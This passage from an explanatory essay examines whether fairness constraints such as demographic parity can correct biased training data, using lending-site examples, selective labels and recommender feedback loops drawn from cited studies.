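In the example, this inequality is 0.16 < 0.6. If the left side were larger than the right, the constrained rule would reject everyone. The full conditions also allow for missing cases. They hold for any severity of bias if the disadvantaged group is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule errs in fewer than a third of cases.

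The result requires that the best rule accept the same share of both groups and err equally often in both. It also assumes that data is unlimited and that good cases are mislabelled at random. The last assumption is doubtful for Kiva, where lenders' preferences depend on the borrower's photo.

Demographic parity fails when good cases are missing from the records. Suppose half of the loans in each sector are good, the features identify them perfectly, and half of the good transport loans are missing. Only a third of the recorded transport loans are then good. To promote half of the recorded transport loans, as it does for shop loans, the site has to include a quarter of the bad ones. Applied to all loans, this rule promotes 62.5% of transport loans and 50% of shop loans.

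But parity works as well as equal opportunity if the records mislabel loans and none are missing. In the table, the best rule promotes half of each sector, and every other rule that promotes equal shares makes more recorded errors. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) gives exact conditions for parity to recover the best rule, which reduce to the inequality above when no cases are missing. However, the printed conditions also hold in the example with missing loans, where parity cannot recover the best rule, so they seem unreliable when good and bad cases go missing at different rates.

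### Experiments with corrected labels

True labels are rarely available, so Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, simulated them. They began with labels they treated as true, added bias against one group, trained models on the biased labels and scored them against both sets. One model used the squared parity gap as its penalty. Fairer models were often less accurate when scored against the biased labels, but they were more accurate than an uncorrected model when scored against the true labels, and this advantage grew with the amount of bias.

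This result assumes that the groups do not truly differ. In the COMPAS reoffending records, they do. When Wick and colleagues treated those records as the truth and then added bias, enforcing fairness reduced true accuracy at first and increased it only once they had added enough bias. The funding-time example has a similar turning point, where bias makes up half of the recorded gap.

Wick and colleagues also reduced the share of good cases from the protected group in the training data. A parity penalty calculated on those data overcorrected and made the model unfair to the other group. Calculating the penalty on unlabelled data without this distortion solved the problem. A lending site could likewise measure the parity gap over all requests, including those without a recorded outcome. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examines these experiments and finds that reweighting the training data corrects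 for missing cases but not for wrong labels. Wrong labels may also do more damage than missing cases. In the experiments of *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), changing a disadvantaged group's good labels to bad ones harmed fairness considerably more than removing its members from the training data.

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, repeated the comparison with a penalty on the absolute parity gap. They simulated credit applications in a world where group membership affects the features and the outcome and in a second world where it does not, and trained all the models in the first. A stronger penalty lowered the AUC on test data from the first world and raised it on test data from the second.

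The next experiment used 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. The penalty slightly lowered the AUC on the recorded approvals and slightly raised it on adjusted data. The effects were small partly because only 5% of the applicants were Black. Closing a gap of 19 points in that population adds only about 0.002 to the MSE, by the formula $p(1-p)\Delta^2$.

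The mortgage result is weak evidence that parity corrects bias. Nobody knows which applicants the lenders would have approved if they had ignored race, so Leininger and colleagues had to construct the fair outcomes. One of their methods gives each Black applicant the values of a white applicant with the same rank, which removes the gap by design. A model with a smaller gap should then score better whether or not discrimination caused the recorded gap.

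### When part of the gap is real

A site usually has only the recorded averages, here 12 and 8, which fit all three cases in the first table. If it has no idea how much of the gap is bias, halving the gap is the safest choice because it adds at most 1 to the true MSE in the three cases, while parity and no correction can each add 4.

Some differences between groups are real. Transport loans might be larger, for instance, and larger loans take longer to fill. The groups in Yao and Huang's simulated courses also had real differences, and parity did not improve accuracy there even against the true ratings. A site can leave the part of a gap that loan size explains and equalise the rest, as Calders and colleagues allowed, but it then has to decide which explanations to accept.

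Overcorrection can hurt the group it is meant to help. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) simulated lending with credit-score data, assuming that a borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after default. Under demographic parity, the bank approved so many Black applicants who were likely to default that the group's average score fell. Neither equal opportunity nor unconstrained profit maximisation lowered it.

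### Records of preference and records of outcome

Clicks and funding times record what lenders wanted. If the lenders are prejudiced, the site measures their prejudice too, and more data of the same kind will not remove it. A default happens after the lenders have decided, so it can show whether they were right to avoid a borrower.

Outcome records can still be biased. Wick and colleagues point out that COMPAS counts only reoffending within two years and assumes that no crime goes uncaught. Its records therefore depend on policing as well as behaviour. On a lending site with auctions, lenders' distrust of a borrower can also raise the interest rate, which may make default more likely.

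Defaults are also visible only for loans that someone funded, which is known as the selective labels problem. In the Prosper data that Fu and colleagues used, unfunded borrowers had debts averaging 51% of their income, compared with 32% for funded borrowers, and 35% of unfunded borrowers owned a home, compared with 47% of funded ones.

Selective labels can even make a disadvantaged group look better than it is. Suppose 20% of shop owners and 20% of taxi drivers would default on a loan. Lenders fund almost every shop owner but only the safest tenth of taxi drivers, and 5% of those drivers default. A model trained on the funded loans may then predict that taxi drivers default about a quarter as often as shop owners, because lenders were so strict with them.

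One remedy is to weight each funded loan by one divided by its probability of being funded, so a loan that had a 2% chance counts as 50 loans. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) warns that small probabilities make training very noisy, since a few unusual loans can dominate the result. The method also fails for borrowers whom lenders never fund, because they have no loans to weight.

### How recommendations change the next records

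Training on data affected by a site's own rankings can widen a gap that lenders' preferences created. Suppose those preferences make transport loans 2 days slower to fund than other loans. The site ranks loans by predicted speed, and each day of predicted gap adds half a day to the lenders' 2 days in the next records. As the site retrains, the recorded gap grows from 2 days to 3, then 3.5, then 3.75, and approaches 4. If the site then switches to equal predictions, the gap falls back to the 2 days caused by lenders' preferences.

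In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) argue that equalising outcomes at one moment may have little lasting effect, because the feedback loop can recreate the gap. They suggest optimising fairness and engagement together over a longer period.

Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*, simulated such a loop on a social network that suggests people to connect with. The network had 1,000 members, 65% of them in a majority group. Majority members started with 30% more connections on average. Over 2,500 steps, members received lists of 20 suggestions. People with larger networks asked for suggestions more often, and people with more in common were more likely to connect. Without a fairness constraint, the majority's lead in average connections grew from 30% to 60%.

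Akpinar and colleagues then added the equal-exposure constraint from Singh and Joachims' linear program. It cut the majority's share of exposure from 75.5% to 66.3%, close to its share of the membership. The gap in average network size still grew, though more slowly, and minority members ended with only about two more connections each than without the constraint. Majority members were still more likely to connect with the people they saw, and they asked for suggestions more often. Constraining expected connections instead of exposure worked slightly better but did not stop the gap from growing.

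These results depend on assumed behaviour that Akpinar and colleagues did not estimate from real members. On a lending site, borrowers do not receive recommendations, so one of the two causes is absent. The other cause applies directly, because equal exposure does not lead to equal funding if lenders skip the transport loans they see.

Parity might do better over time in lending. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) reports a simulation in which demographic parity at first harmed the advantaged group but eventually left both groups better off, while the disadvantaged group stagnated without any constraint. This contrasts with the falling credit scores in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. Which result applies depends on the starting conditions and on how borrowers' prospects change after a loan, and neither simulation establishes which would apply to a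 real site.

Several results favour acting early. Sharma and Deshpande find that a constraint may no longer recover the best rule after the same bias has acted over many rounds, because the disadvantaged group may have few good records left. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (2025) studies users who settle on a favourite creator and shows that no recommender can distribute attention more fairly once all of them have settled.

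### Telling correction from loss

A site can estimate how much of a recorded gap is real only with data that its own recommendations haven't influenced. If such data put the true gap at 1 day instead of 4, the site should aim for a predicted gap of 1 day, which requires a penalty weight of 0.75 in the funding-time example. The site can also test the corrected and uncorrected models on the new data. If the corrected model is more accurate there, at least part of the accuracy it lost on the old records came from correcting their bias.

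Randomised exposure is the most direct way to measure the effect of past rankings. The site shows a random sample of loans in random positions and compares how quickly the sectors fill. In the feedback example, the gap would shrink to 2 days, so the ranking must have caused the other 2. With a standard deviation of 10 days within each sector, the site would need about 800 loans per sector to measure the gap to within a day either way. Akpinar and colleagues note that random recommendations make the service worse for users, so there is reason to keep the sample small. The test also cannot show whether the 2-day gap that remains under random ranking reflects prejudice or a reasonable preference.

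Independent relevance judgements can help answer that question. The site could ask people to rate randomly chosen loans by stated criteria, with the borrower's photo and other irrelevant details removed. If the sectors then receive equal ratings, the lenders were probably reacting to something the criteria exclude. Athey and colleagues isolated a single feature in a similar way by showing participants paired photos. However, judges may share the lenders' prejudices, and someone has to choose the criteria.

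Outcomes after funding, most obviously repayment, provide a standard that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the borrower. Jenq and colleagues found no justification in repayment for Kiva lenders' preferences about borrowers' looks. Sale prices provide a similar standard in the property tax study by Smith and colleagues, because buyers and sellers negotiate them with much more information than assessors have.

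To deal with selective labels, a commercial lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject and record how many repay. If taxi drivers in this sample repaid more often than shopkeepers with the same predicted risk, the model was underrating taxi drivers, and raising their scores would improve accuracy. Repayment is a less complete standard on Kiva, where many lenders care most about how much a loan improves the borrower's life. Measuring that would require following borrowers for months or years after the loan.
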